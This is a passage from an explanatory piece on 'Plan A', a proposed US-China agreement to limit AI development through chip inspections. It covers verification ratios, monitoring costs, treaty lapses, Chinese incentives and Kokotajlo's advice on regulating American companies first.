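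If inspectors found 98.5 per cent of the chips, there would be about 66 under inspection for every hidden one, and Plan A's designers think a secret project would need more than a decade to become decisive. If they found only 90 per cent, the ratio would be nine to one. Counting chips also becomes less useful as algorithms improve. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic expected researchers to find a way to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted limits on publishing research, whereas Plan A favours openness. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once a dangerous system needs only a university's computers, nobody can verify such a deal. Plan A would also try to slow algorithmic progress, but that would only delay the problem.

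The monitoring technology does not exist yet. Astral Codex Ten expects it to take one or two years to develop, while Kokotajlo thinks there is about an even chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Cost is not the obstacle, since Rodriguez and Cox put it at a few billion dollars at first and then up to 1 per cent of the price of each data centre. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, a study of the lessons of nuclear treaties for AI, Baker (2023) doubts that states will accept expensive inspections while AI security is a low priority, but thinks this may change as the risks become more pressing.

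Promises can also lapse. Astral Codex Ten cites the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. The risk of such lapses is one reason Plan A is meant to be finished within a couple of decades. Other agreements have lasted, including the 1963 test ban, but that ban required little of countries that could go on testing underground, whereas Plan A would require the leader to give up most of its lead.

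Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would like Plan A because it would gain access to American algorithms and time to catch up, both of which Washington would refuse to give. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspection can show whether each side is keeping a bargain, but it cannot settle who should be ahead. Plan A's designers reply that both countries would be frightened enough by the time of such a deal to prefer a tie, and that the growth AI brings would leave plenty to share. They put the chance of anything like their plan happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo thinks there would still be about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe if it did.

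Delay may favour the less careful country, since the American lead is too short to survive a long pause that China did not match. Kokotajlo doubts that Chinese companies could keep up their pace during an American pause, because much of their progress builds on American work. He now advises the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. That would be quicker than negotiating a treaty, but its success depends on how far Chinese laboratories could get without American ideas to follow.
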